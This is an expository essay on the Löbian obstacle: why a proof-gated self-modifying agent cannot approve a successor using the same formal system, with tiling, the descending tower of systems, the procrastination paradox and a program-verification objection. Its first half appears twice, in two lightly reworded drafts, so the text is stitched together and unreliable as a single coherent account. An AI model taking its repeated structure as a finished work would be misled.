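# Is the Löbian obstacle real, or an artifact of proof-based agents?

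## Löb's theorem and the agent that acts only on proof

The Löbian obstacle is a difficulty in the mathematical theory of agents that modify themselves or build other agents. It concerns an idealized agent that takes an action only after proving, in some fixed formal system, that the action meets its goal. The difficulty arises when the action is to create a successor (an agent that it builds, or becomes by changing itself) that reasons in the same system. To approve the successor in the natural way, the agent would have to prove that whatever its own system proves is true, and no consistent system of the relevant kind can prove that about itself. The obstacle is named after the logician Martin Löb, who published the underlying theorem in 1955.

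Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in a 2013 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. They were looking for agent designs that "tile", meaning that an agent of that design is willing to leave later agents with the same design. The mathematician Benja Fallenstein explained the motivation in an MIRI interview, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. If an AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and the improved version does the same, the process may run through a very long series of rewrites, and we would like the last version to have the goals of the first. The obstacle affects one seemingly safe way to arrange this, which is to build an AI that accepts a rewrite only after proving that it leads to a good outcome.

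People disagree about how much the Löbian obstacle matters. Critics say that it affects only agents that act only on proof, and that agents can avoid it by using probabilities or by trusting their successors as people trust colleagues. Defenders say that some version of it comes back for any agent that needs very high confidence in its own future reasoning. Judging between these views requires knowing exactly what the result assumes.

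### Provability and Löb's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference, precise enough that a computer can check whether a list of formulas is a proof. Two examples are Peano arithmetic, which deals with the whole numbers, and ZFC, the set theory that mathematicians usually take as their foundation. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to code formulas and proofs as numbers. A system that handles arithmetic can therefore express claims about proofs, including its own proofs. For a system T and a sentence S, the formula □S (read "box S") means that T contains a proof of S.

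□S is a claim about strings of symbols, whereas S is about whatever S happens to concern. Someone who relies on T believes that □S never holds without S. In the language of T, this belief becomes the soundness schema, the collection of all sentences of the form □S → S ("if this system proves S, then S"), one for each sentence S. The belief can't be written as the single sentence "everything T proves is true" because, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski's, the language of T has no formula that picks out its own true sentences.

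Löb's theorem says that if a sufficiently strong system proves "if S is provable, then S", it already proves S. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the puzzles facing agents that are part of the world they act on, write it as □(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "the system proves". With the outer boxes, the theorem is a statement that the system can prove about itself.

The contrapositive of Löb's theorem is easier to understand. If T does not prove a sentence S, then T does not prove "if T proves S, then S" either. For example, if T is consistent, it does not prove even that if it proved "2 + 2 = 5", then 2 + 2 would be 5. T proves instances of the soundness schema only when S is already a theorem of T, and in those cases the conditional follows trivially from S.

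The proof uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. For any S, Gödel's methods supply a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that L is provable, since a proof is a finite object that T can check, and from these two facts T proves S. This argument is simple enough to formalize in T, so T proves □L → □S. By the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, T also proves □S → S. Together these give □L → S, which T proves equivalent to L. So T proves L, hence □L, and hence S.

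Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this strength proves its own consistency, is a special case of Löb's theorem. Readers work through the derivation in the discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*. "No contradiction is provable" is logically equivalent to "if a contradiction is provable, then a contradiction holds", which is an instance of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this instance also proves the contradiction.

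### An agent behind a proof gate

A proof-gated agent takes an action only after proving that the action meets its goal or safety condition. In the simplest version, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent acts in a fully known, deterministic environment and has a goal G that the outcome either satisfies or doesn't. It performs an action b only if it has proved that b achieves G.

Later papers give the agent more structure. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, describes an agent with a suggester, which searches for an action together with a proof, and a verifier, which executes the action if and only if the proof is valid. If the suggester finds nothing, the agent follows a fallback policy, which can be to do nothing. The suggester must prove that its action does at least as well, in expected utility, as the fallback. The agent can therefore be quite unsure what the world is like,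 as long as it is certain of this comparison. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, note that this closely resembles the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved the rewrite useful.

The arrangement is appealing because the suggester can be very clever without having to be especially trustworthy. As long as the theorems of T are true, the proof requirement blocks any action worse than the fallback. The designers rely on this argument when they decide to switch the agent on, but the agent runs into trouble when it tries to make the same argument about its successor.

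The agent would like to do so without working out what the successor will do. If it could predict each of the successor's moves, the successor would hardly be an improvement on it. The Vingean principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is the requirement that an agent be able to trust a more capable successor without predicting its particular actions. *Vingean reflection* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good grounds to think that it was trying to win and going about it effectively. Demski and Garrabrant give the everyday example of someone driving to an unfamiliar city, who plans the route beforehand but not every step, and leaves the rest to a later self. A technical report by Fallenstein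 and Soares, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced, is also about how an agent could reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. In the formal work, the principle means that the agent may prove things about *every* action the successor might take, but may not rely on knowing which one it will take.

### The derivation

Suppose the agent and its successor both use the system T and have the goal G. The statement "b achieves G" means that, given the action b, the environment ends up in a state that satisfies G.

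1. The successor takes an action b only if it has proved in T that b achieves G. The agent can establish this by inspecting the successor's source code. So T proves: for every b, if the successor takes b, then □(b achieves G).
2. To approve the successor, the agent needs something else. T must prove: for every b, if the successor takes b, then b achieves G.
3. What separates the two lines is the box. The natural way to remove it is to prove, for every b, that □(b achieves G) → (b achieves G). In words: if the successor proves that action b achieves G, then b achieves G.
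4. Each sentence in line 3 has the form □S → S. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves it also proves S. So T proves, for every b, that b achieves G.

The agent set out to show that any action passing the successor's gate is good, but in line 4 it proves that every action is good, including those that wreck the goal. If T can also prove that some action fails, which is easy for most goals, then T is inconsistent and proves everything. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, where an action has to do at least as well as the fallback, the agent proves that every action open to its successor meets this standard. It follows that the fallback, which was included for safety, is no better than any other action available.

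A consistent T therefore does not contain the premises of line 3, and the approval never arrives. That is the Löbian obstacle.

Soares's treatment shows how narrow the failure is. The agent must prove four things about a proposed successor: that it has the suggester and verifier structure, that its fallback is at least as good as the agent's own, that the action under consideration installs it, and that its system satisfies the soundness schema. The first three are facts about code and machinery. Soares even relaxes the third, so that the agent can allow for cosmic rays and hardware faults as long as the action is still worth the risk. In some toy environments, such as Botworld, a grid world of programmable robots, an agent with enough knowledge of the rules can prove all three, but it still cannot prove the soundness schema, however simple the environment is.

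An agent can't avoid the obstacle by choosing not to modify itself. Fallenstein and Soares treat that decision as another choice of the agent's next policy, and tomorrow's unchanged agent is a successor whose formal system is exactly as strong as today's. Demski and Garrabrant make the more general point that, for an agent that is part of its environment, there is no deep difference between building a successor with the right goals and keeping its own goals unchanged.

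The designers' trust in T is not part of T, so the agent cannot use it in its proofs. In the interview, Fallenstein raises the objection that the agent should trust T because its designers do, or they would have chosen another system, and grants that this reasoning looks perfectly sensible. If the designers add their trust as a new axiom, "whatever T proves is true", they get a stronger system, T+, which proves that T is sound. But if the agent and its successor are both to reason in T+, the agent needs to know that T+ is sound, and T+ can no more prove its own soundness than T could. One can instead use a self-referential construction, like the one that produced L, to write an axiom that refers to the enlarged system itself. The resulting system proves its own soundness schema and is therefore inconsistent.

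The derivation blocks only one route to line 2, the general inference "proved, therefore true". A proof-gated agent can still approve a successor without a soundness schema if it can predict the particular action the successor will take and prove that this action achieves G, or if it can check every action available to the successor one by one. But then the agent has done the successor's thinking in advance. A human engineer would readily accept a successor identical to the agent except for a proof checker that runs twice as fast, because it applies the same standard to more candidates. The agent cannot use that reason, because it has not examined the extra candidates and could trust the successor's proofs about them only through the blocked inference.

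### A chain that runs out

An agent may be able to trust a successor that uses a *weaker* system, because Löb's theorem only prevents a system from proving its own soundness schema or that of a system at least as strong. This suggests that an agent could start with a fixed amount of proof strength and give up some of it each time it modifies itself.

Let T0 be an ordinary system such as ZFC. Let T1 be T0 plus the soundness schema for T0, T2 be T1 plus the soundness schema for T1, and T3 be T2 plus the soundness schema for T2. For each sentence S, every system after T0 proves that if the system before it proves S, then S.

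An agent that reasons in T3 can now approve a successor that reasons in T2. Line 3 of the derivation goes through because the box refers to proofs in T2 while the agent is working in T3, so Löb's theorem does not apply. The second agent can approve a third that uses T1, and the third can approve a fourth that uses T0, which makes three approvals in all. The fourth agent has no weaker system in the series to give a successor, and it cannot approve one that uses T0. Fallenstein and Soares start their example from T7 and get seven rewrites, and they do not find the solution particularly satisfactory. They do give reason to think the tower itself is sound mathematics, since every level is consistent if one assumes ZFC together with a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite set that set theorists commonly assume exists.

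The construction can continue past all the finite levels, to a system Tω that justifies trust in every Tn, and further still. An agent using Tω can put off deciding how many generations it wants. But its first successor must use some particular Tn, and since n is finite, only finitely many generations can follow. The chain ends from any starting level, because the levels are indexed by ordinals, each successor must use a lower level, and no sequence of ordinals descends forever.

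Besides running out of levels, the scheme makes each generation worse at mathematics than its parent. Goodstein's theorem illustrates the loss. It says that certain sequences of whole numbers, which may grow enormously at first, always come down to zero. Peano arithmetic proves this for each particular starting number but does not prove that it holds for all of them. Adding the soundness schema, in a form that covers statements about an arbitrary number n, makes the general theorem provable, because the system can verify that Peano arithmetic has a proof for every n and can now infer that the claim is true for every n. An agent that steps down a level gives up conclusions of this kind. Self-improvement was meant to produce agents that reason better, so a scheme in which every child has to know less than its parent is an awkward basis for it.

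### What the argument takes for granted

The derivation uses five assumptions.

1. The agent acts only on proof. A strong but unproved conviction that the successor is safe does not open the gate.
2. The agent approves the successor's reasoning wholesale. It accepts "proved, therefore true" for every statement that the successor might use to license an action, before it has seen any of the proofs.
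3. The successor's system is at least as strong as the agent's own. If it is stronger, things are no better: the stronger system proves everything that T proves, so to vouch for it is to vouch for T as well.
4. The agent does not know in advance which actions the successor will take.
5. Provability obeys the standard rules. If T proves S, then T proves □S. If T proves that A implies B is provable, then it proves that □A implies □B. And T proves □S → □□S, that whatever is provable is provably provable. The argument about the sentence L uses all three.

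Each later section drops or weakens at least one of these assumptions and describes what then becomes possible. Some constructions keep the proofs and change assumption 2 or 5. Any agent that acts on probabilities drops assumption 1.

The obstacle arises even when the agent is uncertain about its surroundings, as Soares's relaxed condition shows. It also arises without any conflict of goals, since the agent in the derivation cannot approve even a successor that has exactly the same goals and reasons in exactly the same way.

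### What it could mean for the obstacle to be real

People who argue over whether the obstacle is "real" are often defending or attacking different claims. There are at least three such claims, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

The mildest claim is that proof-gated agents face the obstacle. This follows mathematically from the five assumptions, and nobody disputes it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from this claim in *Understanding Trust*. They write that research on tiling began with agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion, and that Löb's theorem got in the way. They credit Stuart Armstrong with the remark that probabilistic reasoners escape this particular obstacle, a claim about its scope that doesn't dispute the mathematics.

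A bolder claim is that every reasoner who reflects on its own reasoning meets something like the obstacle, whether or not it uses proofs. Demski and Garrabrant come close to this when they describe the obstacle, without mentioning formal systems, as the inconsistency of agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning. Demski's 2024 project description, *Seeking Collaborators*, frames the wider research problem as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. Fallenstein argues for the bolder claim by grouping Löb's theorem with Tarski's theorem about truth, Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide for all other programs whether they halt, and Russell's paradox about sets, which all rest on a similar trick of self-reference. Similar arguments also trouble simple ways of reasoning with probabilities, and she thinks it unlikely that the problem will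 vanish on its own once probabilities replace proofs. The resemblance is a good reason to look for trouble, but it does not establish the claim, because the classical theorems are about exact notions such as truth and halting. Whether their limits also apply to approximations has to be settled case by case.

Fallenstein and Soares use a story to answer the suspicion that the problem is merely an artifact of formal proof. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now or wait, and if it waits, it will be in the same position a moment later with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, then next time it will either press the button or have found a sound argument that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so it concludes that waiting is fine. It reasons like this at every moment and never presses the button. They call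 this the procrastination paradox, and the informal version depends only on the agent's trust in its later reasoning, not on any particular logic. I find no gap in the story, but it shows what happens when an agent trusts its later reasoning too much, while the Löbian obstacle is that an agent trusts it too little.

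## Löb's theorem and the agent that acts only on proof

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in the mathematical theory of agents that modify themselves or build other agents. It concerns an idealized agent that acts only after proving, in a fixed formal system, that the action meets its goal. The problem arises when the action is to create a successor (a later agent that it builds, or becomes by changing itself) that reasons in the same system. To approve the successor in the natural way, the agent would have to prove that whatever its system proves is true, and no consistent system of the relevant kind can prove that about itself. The obstacle is named after the logician Martin Löb, who published the underlying theorem in 1955.

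Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in a 2013 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. They were looking for agent designs that "tile", meaning that an agent of that design is willing to leave behind later agents of the same design. The mathematician Benja Fallenstein explained the motivation in an interview, MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. If an AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and the improved version does the same, there may be a very long series of rewrites, and we would want the last version to have the goals of the first. The Löbian obstacle is a problem for one seemingly safe way to arrange this, in which the AI accepts a rewrite only after proving that it leads to a good outcome.

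People disagree about how much the Löbian obstacle matters. Critics say that it affects only agents that act solely on proof, and that agents avoid it if they use probabilities or trust their successors as people trust colleagues. Defenders say that some version of it affects any agent that needs very high confidence in its own future reasoning. To judge between them, one has to know exactly what the result assumes.

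### Provability and Löb's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference, precise enough that a computer can check whether a list of formulas is a proof. Two examples are Peano arithmetic, which deals with the whole numbers, and ZFC, the set theory that mathematicians usually take as their foundation. Kurt Gödel found in 1931 that formulas and proofs can be coded as numbers, so a system that handles arithmetic can express claims about proofs, including its own proofs. For a system T and a sentence S, the formula □S (read "box S") means that S has a proof in T.

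□S is a claim about strings of symbols, while S may be about anything. Someone who relies on T believes that whenever □S holds, S does too. In the language of T, this belief becomes the soundness schema, the collection of all sentences of the form □S → S ("if this system proves S, then S"), one for each sentence S. No single sentence of that language can express "everything T proves is true", because it would need a formula that picks out the language's true sentences, and Alfred Tarski proved that the language has no such formula.

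By Löb's theorem, if a sufficiently strong system proves "if P is provable, then P", it already proves P. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the puzzles facing agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write this as □(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "is provable". The outer boxes make the theorem a statement that the system can prove about itself.

If T is consistent, it does not prove "2 + 2 = 5". By Löb's theorem, it does not even prove the conditional "if T proves that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5". In general, T proves an instance of the soundness schema only when it also proves S itself, so the conditional adds nothing to what T can prove.

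The proof uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. For any S, Gödel's methods give a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that L is provable, since a proof is a finite object that T can check, and from these two facts T proves S. This argument can be carried out inside T, so T proves □L → □S. By the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, T also proves □S → S. Together these give □L → S, which T proves equivalent to L. So T proves L, then □L, and therefore S.

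Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this strength proves its own consistency, is a special case of Löb's theorem. Readers work through the derivation in the discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*. "No contradiction is provable" is logically equivalent to "if a contradiction is provable, then a contradiction holds", which is one instance of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this instance also proves the contradiction.

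### An agent behind a proof gate

A proof-gated agent takes an action only after proving that the action meets its goal or safety condition. In the simplest version, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent operates in a fully known, deterministic environment and has a goal G that the outcome either satisfies or does not. It performs an action b only if it has proved that b achieves G.

Later papers give the agent more structure. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, describes an agent with two components: a suggester, which searches for an action together with a proof, and a verifier, which executes the action if and only if the proof is valid. The suggester must prove that its action has at least as much expected utility as a fallback policy, which the agent follows when the suggester finds nothing. The fallback may be to do nothing. The agent can be uncertain about the world as long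 as it can prove this inequality. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, note that this design is close to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved the rewrite useful.

This design is appealing because it can use a very clever suggester that isn't especially trustworthy. As long as the theorems of T are true, the proof requirement blocks any action worse than the fallback. The designers rely on this same argument when they decide to switch the agent on, but the agent runs into trouble when it tries to repeat the argument about its successor.

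An agent should be able to trust a more capable successor without predicting its particular actions. This requirement is called the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. If the agent could predict each of the successor's moves, the successor would hardly be an improvement on it. The article *Vingean reflection* illustrates the principle with Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good grounds to think that it was trying to win and going about it effectively. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who drives to an unfamiliar city, planning the route beforehand but not every step, and leaving the rest to a later self. A technical report by Fallenstein and Soares, introduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015),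 is also about how an agent could reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. In the formal work, the principle means that the agent may prove things about *every* action the successor might take, but may not rely on knowing which one it will take.

### The derivation

Suppose the agent and its successor both use the system T and have the goal G. The statement "b achieves G" means that the environment, given the action b, ends up in a state that satisfies G.

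1. The successor takes an action b only if it has proved in T that b achieves G. The agent can establish this by inspecting the successor's source code. So T proves: for every b, if the successor takes b, then □(b achieves G).
2. To approve the successor, the agent needs something else. T must prove: for every b, if the successor takes b, then b achieves G.
3. What separates the two lines is the box. The natural way to remove it is to prove, for every b, that □(b achieves G) → (b achieves G). In words: if the successor proves that action b achieves G, then b achieves G.
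4. Each sentence in line 3 has the form □S → S. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves it also proves S. So T proves, for every b, that b achieves G.

The agent set out to prove that any action that passes the successor's gate is good, but line 4 proves that every action is good, including those that wreck the goal. If T can also prove that some action fails, as it easily can for most goals, then T is inconsistent and proves everything. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, where an action has to do at least as well as the fallback, the agent proves that every action open to its successor meets this standard. By the agent's own reasoning, the cautious fallback, which was included for safety, is then the worst policy available.

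The Löbian obstacle is therefore that a consistent T does not prove line 3, so approval is never given, unless every action provably achieves G anyway, in which case the gate is unnecessary.

Soares's treatment shows how narrow the failure is. The agent has to prove that a proposed successor has the suggester and verifier structure, that its fallback is at least as good as the agent's own, that the action under consideration would install it, and that its system satisfies the soundness schema. The first three are facts about code and machinery. Soares even relaxes the installation requirement, so that the agent can allow for cosmic rays and hardware faults as long as the gamble is still worth taking. Some toy environments, such as Botworld, a grid world of programmable robots, have rules simple enough for the first three proofs, but the agent can't prove the soundness schema no matter how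 simple the environment is.

The agent also can't avoid the problem by choosing not to modify itself. Fallenstein and Soares treat that decision as another choice of the agent's next policy, so tomorrow's unchanged agent is a successor whose formal system is exactly as strong as today's. Demski and Garrabrant argue more generally that, for an agent that is part of its environment, building a successor with the right goals is not deeply different from making sure its own goals don't change.

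The designers' trust in T doesn't let the agent prove that T is sound, because that trust is not part of T. In the interview, Fallenstein raises the objection that the agent should trust T because its designers do, since they would otherwise have chosen another system, and grants that this reasoning looks perfectly sensible. Adding their trust to T as a set of new axioms, "whatever T proves is true", gives a stronger system, T+, which does prove that T is sound. But the agent now reasons in T+, and if its successor is to do the same, the agent needs to know that T+ is sound. T+ can't prove its own soundness any more than T could. One can instead write axioms that refer to the enlarged system itself, using the sort of self-referential construction that produced L. The resulting system proves its own soundness schema, but it is inconsistent.

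The derivation blocks one route to line 2, the general route through "proved, therefore true". A proof-gated agent can still approve a successor if it can predict which action the successor will take and prove that this action achieves G, or if it can check every action on the successor's menu one by one. Neither case needs the soundness schema, but both require the agent to do the successor's thinking in advance. Consider a successor identical to the agent except that its proof checker runs twice as fast. A human engineer would accept the change at once because the new version applies the same standard to more candidates. The agent cannot use that reason, because it has not examined the extra candidates and would have to rely on "proved, therefore true" to trust the successor's proofs about them.

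### A chain that runs out

Löb's theorem does not prevent a system from proving the soundness schema of a weaker one, so an agent may be able to trust a successor that uses a weaker system. This suggests that an agent could start with a fixed amount of proof strength and give up some of it with each self-modification.

Let T0 be an ordinary system such as ZFC. Let T1 be T0 plus the soundness schema for T0, and define T2 from T1 and T3 from T2 in the same way. For every sentence S, each system above T0 proves that if the system just below it proves S, then S.

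An agent that reasons in T3 can now approve a successor that reasons in T2. Line 3 of the derivation holds because the box refers to proofs in T2 while the agent is working in T3, so Löb's theorem does not apply. The second-generation agent can approve a third that uses T1, and the third can approve a fourth that uses T0. The fourth cannot approve a successor, because the series has no system weaker than T0 and the agent cannot vouch for its own. Fallenstein and Soares start their example from T7, which allows seven rewrites, and they do not find the solution particularly satisfactory. Every system in the series is consistent if one assumes ZFC together with a strongly inaccessible cardinal (a very large kind of infinity), the usual assumption for showing that ZFC is consistent.

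The construction can continue past the finite levels to a system Tω that justifies trust in every Tn, and further still. An agent using Tω can put off deciding how many generations it wants, but its first successor must use some particular Tn, where n is finite. The line of successors must end wherever it starts, because each successor uses a lower level, the levels are indexed by ordinals, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

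Besides running out of levels, the scheme has the drawback that each generation can prove less than its parent. Goodstein's theorem is an example of what is lost. It is about certain sequences of whole numbers that may grow enormously at first but always reach zero eventually. Peano arithmetic proves this for each particular starting number, but does not prove that it holds for all of them. If we add the soundness schema, in a form that covers statements about an arbitrary number n, the general theorem follows, because the enlarged system can verify that Peano arithmetic has a proof for every n and can then infer that the claim is true for every n. An agent that steps down a level gives up conclusions of this kind. This makes the scheme an awkward basis for self-improvement, which was meant to produce agents that reason better.

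### What the argument takes for granted

The derivation uses five assumptions.

1. The agent acts only on proof. A strong but unproved conviction that the successor is safe does not open the gate.
2. The agent approves the successor's reasoning wholesale. It accepts "proved, therefore true" for every statement that the successor might use to license an action, before it has seen any of the proofs.
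3. The successor's system is at least as strong as the agent's own. If it is stronger, things are no better: the stronger system proves everything that T proves, so to vouch for it is to vouch for T as well.
4. The agent does not know in advance which actions the successor will take.
5. Provability obeys the standard rules. If T proves S, then T proves □S. T proves that if "A implies B" and A are both provable, then so is B. And T proves □S → □□S, that whatever is provable is provably provable. The argument about the sentence L uses all of these.

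Each later section drops or weakens at least one of these assumptions. For instance, some constructions still require proofs but change what the agent has to prove, while assumption 1 no longer holds for an agent that acts on probabilities.

The obstacle can arise even when the agent is uncertain about its surroundings, as Soares's relaxed condition shows. It also doesn't depend on a conflict of goals, since the agent in the derivation cannot approve a successor that has exactly the same goals and reasons in exactly the same way.

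### What it could mean for the obstacle to be real

People who argue over whether the obstacle is "real" are often defending or attacking different claims. They make at least three, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

The mildest claim is that proof-gated agents face the obstacle. This follows mathematically from the five assumptions, and nobody disputes it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) treat it as background in *Understanding Trust*. They explain that research on tiling began with agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion, and that Löb's theorem obstructed this approach. They credit Stuart Armstrong with the remark that probabilistic reasoners escape this obstacle, which concerns its scope and doesn't challenge the mathematics.

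A bolder claim is that every reasoner who reflects on its own reasoning meets something like the obstacle, whether or not it uses proofs. Demski and Garrabrant come close to this when they describe the obstacle, without mentioning formal systems, as the inconsistency of agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning. Demski's 2024 project description, *Seeking Collaborators*, widens the research problem to the question of when one intelligence can trust another. Fallenstein supports the bolder claim by grouping Löb's theorem with Tarski's theorem about truth, Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide for all other programs whether they halt, and Russell's paradox about sets, which all rest on a similar trick of self-reference. Similar arguments also cause problems for simple ways of reasoning with probabilities, and she thinks that replacing proofs with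 probabilities is unlikely to remove the problem by itself. These similarities are a good reason to look for obstacles in other kinds of reasoning, but they don't establish the claim. The classical theorems are about exact notions, and whether a limit on an exact notion also applies to an approximation has to be settled case by case.

Fallenstein and Soares use an example to answer the suspicion that the problem is an artifact of formal proof. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now or wait, in which case it will face the same choice a moment later, running the same code. It reasons that if it waits, then next time it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. Since the button gets pressed in both cases, the agent concludes that it can wait. It reasons like this at every moment and never presses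 the button. They call this the procrastination paradox, and it arises from the agent's trust in its later reasoning, whatever logic the agent uses.

That is a real difficulty for agents of many kinds, though not quite the same as the Löbian obstacle. The procrastinating agent trusts itself too much, while the agent in the derivation trusts itself too little. Fallenstein and Soares connect the two by observing that an agent reasoning in plain ZFC cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button. Any solution to the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back, but this doesn't prove that an agent that can act without proof would be unable to approve its successor.

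The most consequential claim is that the obstacle will matter for AI systems that people actually build. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his June 2013 announcement of the paper, Yudkowsky grants that its content is very far from how a realistic AI would work, but defends it by analogy with chess. A description of a perfect player with unlimited computing power is a long way from Deep Blue, but someone who cannot give even that description is confused about the game and has no hope of building a player with limited power. Similarly, he argues, someone who cannot say how an idealized agent could approve its successor must be very far from building a real one that stays stable as it rewrites itself. He adds that nobody can be certain the analogy holds.

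A commenter on the announcement argued that work on this model would probably have no bearing on the AI that eventually arrived. One could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that retunes its own evaluation weights, and perhaps ten billion such models were about equally likely. Yudkowsky replied that a formal model lets people say exactly what fails. For example, the split between suggester and verifier does not carry over to agents that weigh probabilities, because new evidence can overturn a probable conclusion, whereas new axioms never overturn a proof. This is a fair defense of the paper as research, but a weaker answer to the commenter's question of why this model should be more relevant than the others. The analogy to a perfect chess player works because Deep Blue's search was a cut-down version of that player's search, but it is disputed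 whether an AI that evaluates a change to itself is doing a cut-down version of proving a theorem.

Fallenstein argues more directly that an AI that is to keep its goals through billions of rewrites can accept only a tiny risk at each one, and that machine-checked proof is the only known way to get the risk that low. If she is right, builders would have a reason to require a proof before each rewrite, whatever the rest of the system looked like. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes that self-modifying programs attach proofs to their modifications, now that verification tools and large language models have improved. Whether Löb's theorem would be a problem for such a system depends on what has to be proved. Proving that the new code has a fixed property is ordinary program verification, but guaranteeing that every action the new code will later prove good really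 is good would need the soundness schema.

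## Keeping proofs but changing what must be proved

The agent in the derivation gets stuck because it cannot prove that whatever its successor proves is true. Engineers routinely prove facts about programs without needing anything like that statement. Perhaps a proof-gated agent could approve its successors if its designers required it to prove something else.

### An objection from program verification

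Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had published on verifying systems that behave partly at random, pressed this objection in an online exchange with Fallenstein in 2013. Program analyzers are programs that check other programs. Given a program and a specification, such as "never access memory before allocating it", an analyzer either proves that the program meets the specification, finds a counterexample, or reports that it can do neither. Steinhardt suggested that a self-modifying AI could likewise require a proof that each modification is safe. If it finds no proof, it can try a different modification. It will reject some changes that are safe but not provably safe, but he did not think this was very restrictive.

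His example is a program that keeps the state of the world in an array, computes a utility, and picks its actions with a function called chooseAction. The AI tries to prove that if it switches to a new function, chooseAction2, then from some point on its utility will always be higher than it would have been with the old one. This may be impossible to settle for an arbitrary new function, but the AI can choose one that is easy to reason about. It splits the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces, and draws an arrow from one piece to another whenever some state in the first can lead to some state in the second. A computer can then settle questions about paths through this finite diagram by exhaustive search.

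Suppose the program controls a heater and the pieces are "cold", "comfortable" and "dangerously hot". If no path of arrows leads from "comfortable" to "dangerously hot", then the real temperature can't go from one to the other, because the diagram contains every real transition. The diagram usually also contains transitions that never happen. These may make the AI reject a safe program, but they can't make it accept an unsafe one.

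Steinhardt had also remarked that verification works in practice although the general problem is undecidable. Fallenstein replied that undecidability had nothing to do with the argument. Rice's theorem says, roughly, that no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way, and she sketched the proof for Steinhardt's own condition. Suppose chooseAction2 begins by running the supposed decision procedure on itself. If the answer is "yes, this beats the old function", it copies the old function, and otherwise it does something that really is better, so the procedure is wrong either way. One can still verify many useful programs, and nobody at MIRI had claimed otherwise. She said that MIRI's work started from exactly this requirement of a proof with each modification. The obstacle appears when an agent that follows this policy considers a trivial change to itself.

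### Vouching for the millionth generation

Fallenstein then asked how Steinhardt knew that *his* AI would be safe, since he had not inspected the modifications it would one day make. As she reconstructed his reasoning, the AI accepts a modification only with a proof that it is safe, a modification with such a proof really is safe, and so the AI stays safe. She thought this reasoning was fine, but it includes the step from "proved" to "true", and she saw no reason to let the designer take that step while denying it to the AI.

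The AI needs to reason about its successor's reasoning because the chain of successors may be very long. Suppose the versions run from AI_1 to AI_1,000,000. The builders of AI_1 can't examine the last design, which the much smarter AI_999,999 will produce from principles they don't understand. They can only argue that the design is safe because AI_999,999 builds only safe AIs, which is true because AI_999,998 built only safe AIs, and so on back to AI_1. AI_1 isn't smart enough to examine the last design either, so it has to use the same argument. Today's verification tools reason about loops and variables, but this argument needs statements like "The program I am creating will reason correctly about the program it creates", which is the sort of statement that leads to the Löbian obstacle.

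She admitted that she couldn't write down a real self-rewriting AI that faces the obstacle, because she couldn't write down any real general AI. She had only toy models and an informal picture of what a careful AI would do. Steinhardt found this suspicious. The examples he knew from verification and from his own work in AI all suggested that the obstacle wouldn't arise.

Another participant described a verifier he had written for programs running on a simple virtual machine. It tracks which types of data might be on the machine's stack after each instruction, and so proves that no instruction reads the wrong type. The computer fills in the details, but the idea of tracking the stack came from him. He argued that an AI that could only use proof structures prepared by people would have large gaps in its abilities, and that an AI that invents its own is the kind of general prover Löb's theorem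 is about.

Steinhardt's side has a better answer to the million generations than any given in the exchange. Suppose the designers write a checker that tests whether a proposed program contains a certain safety module and the checker itself, both unaltered, and sends every command through the module. The checker is short and always halts, so the designers' system T may well prove it correct. T can then prove, by ordinary induction on the generations, that every descendant has these properties, including the millionth. The proof doesn't need the soundness schema for T, because the descendants pick their successors with the checker and never rely on T.

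This handles length, but only for features that a fixed checker can recognize in code it does not otherwise understand. "Every action of this program will achieve G" is not such a feature. Checking case by case doesn't help much. A commenter on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012) pointed out that a parent that must consider each action of its child, for each sensor reading and each state of the world, can handle only a child far smaller than itself. So the disagreement is largely about whether the safety of a very capable AI can be reduced to fixed, checkable features.

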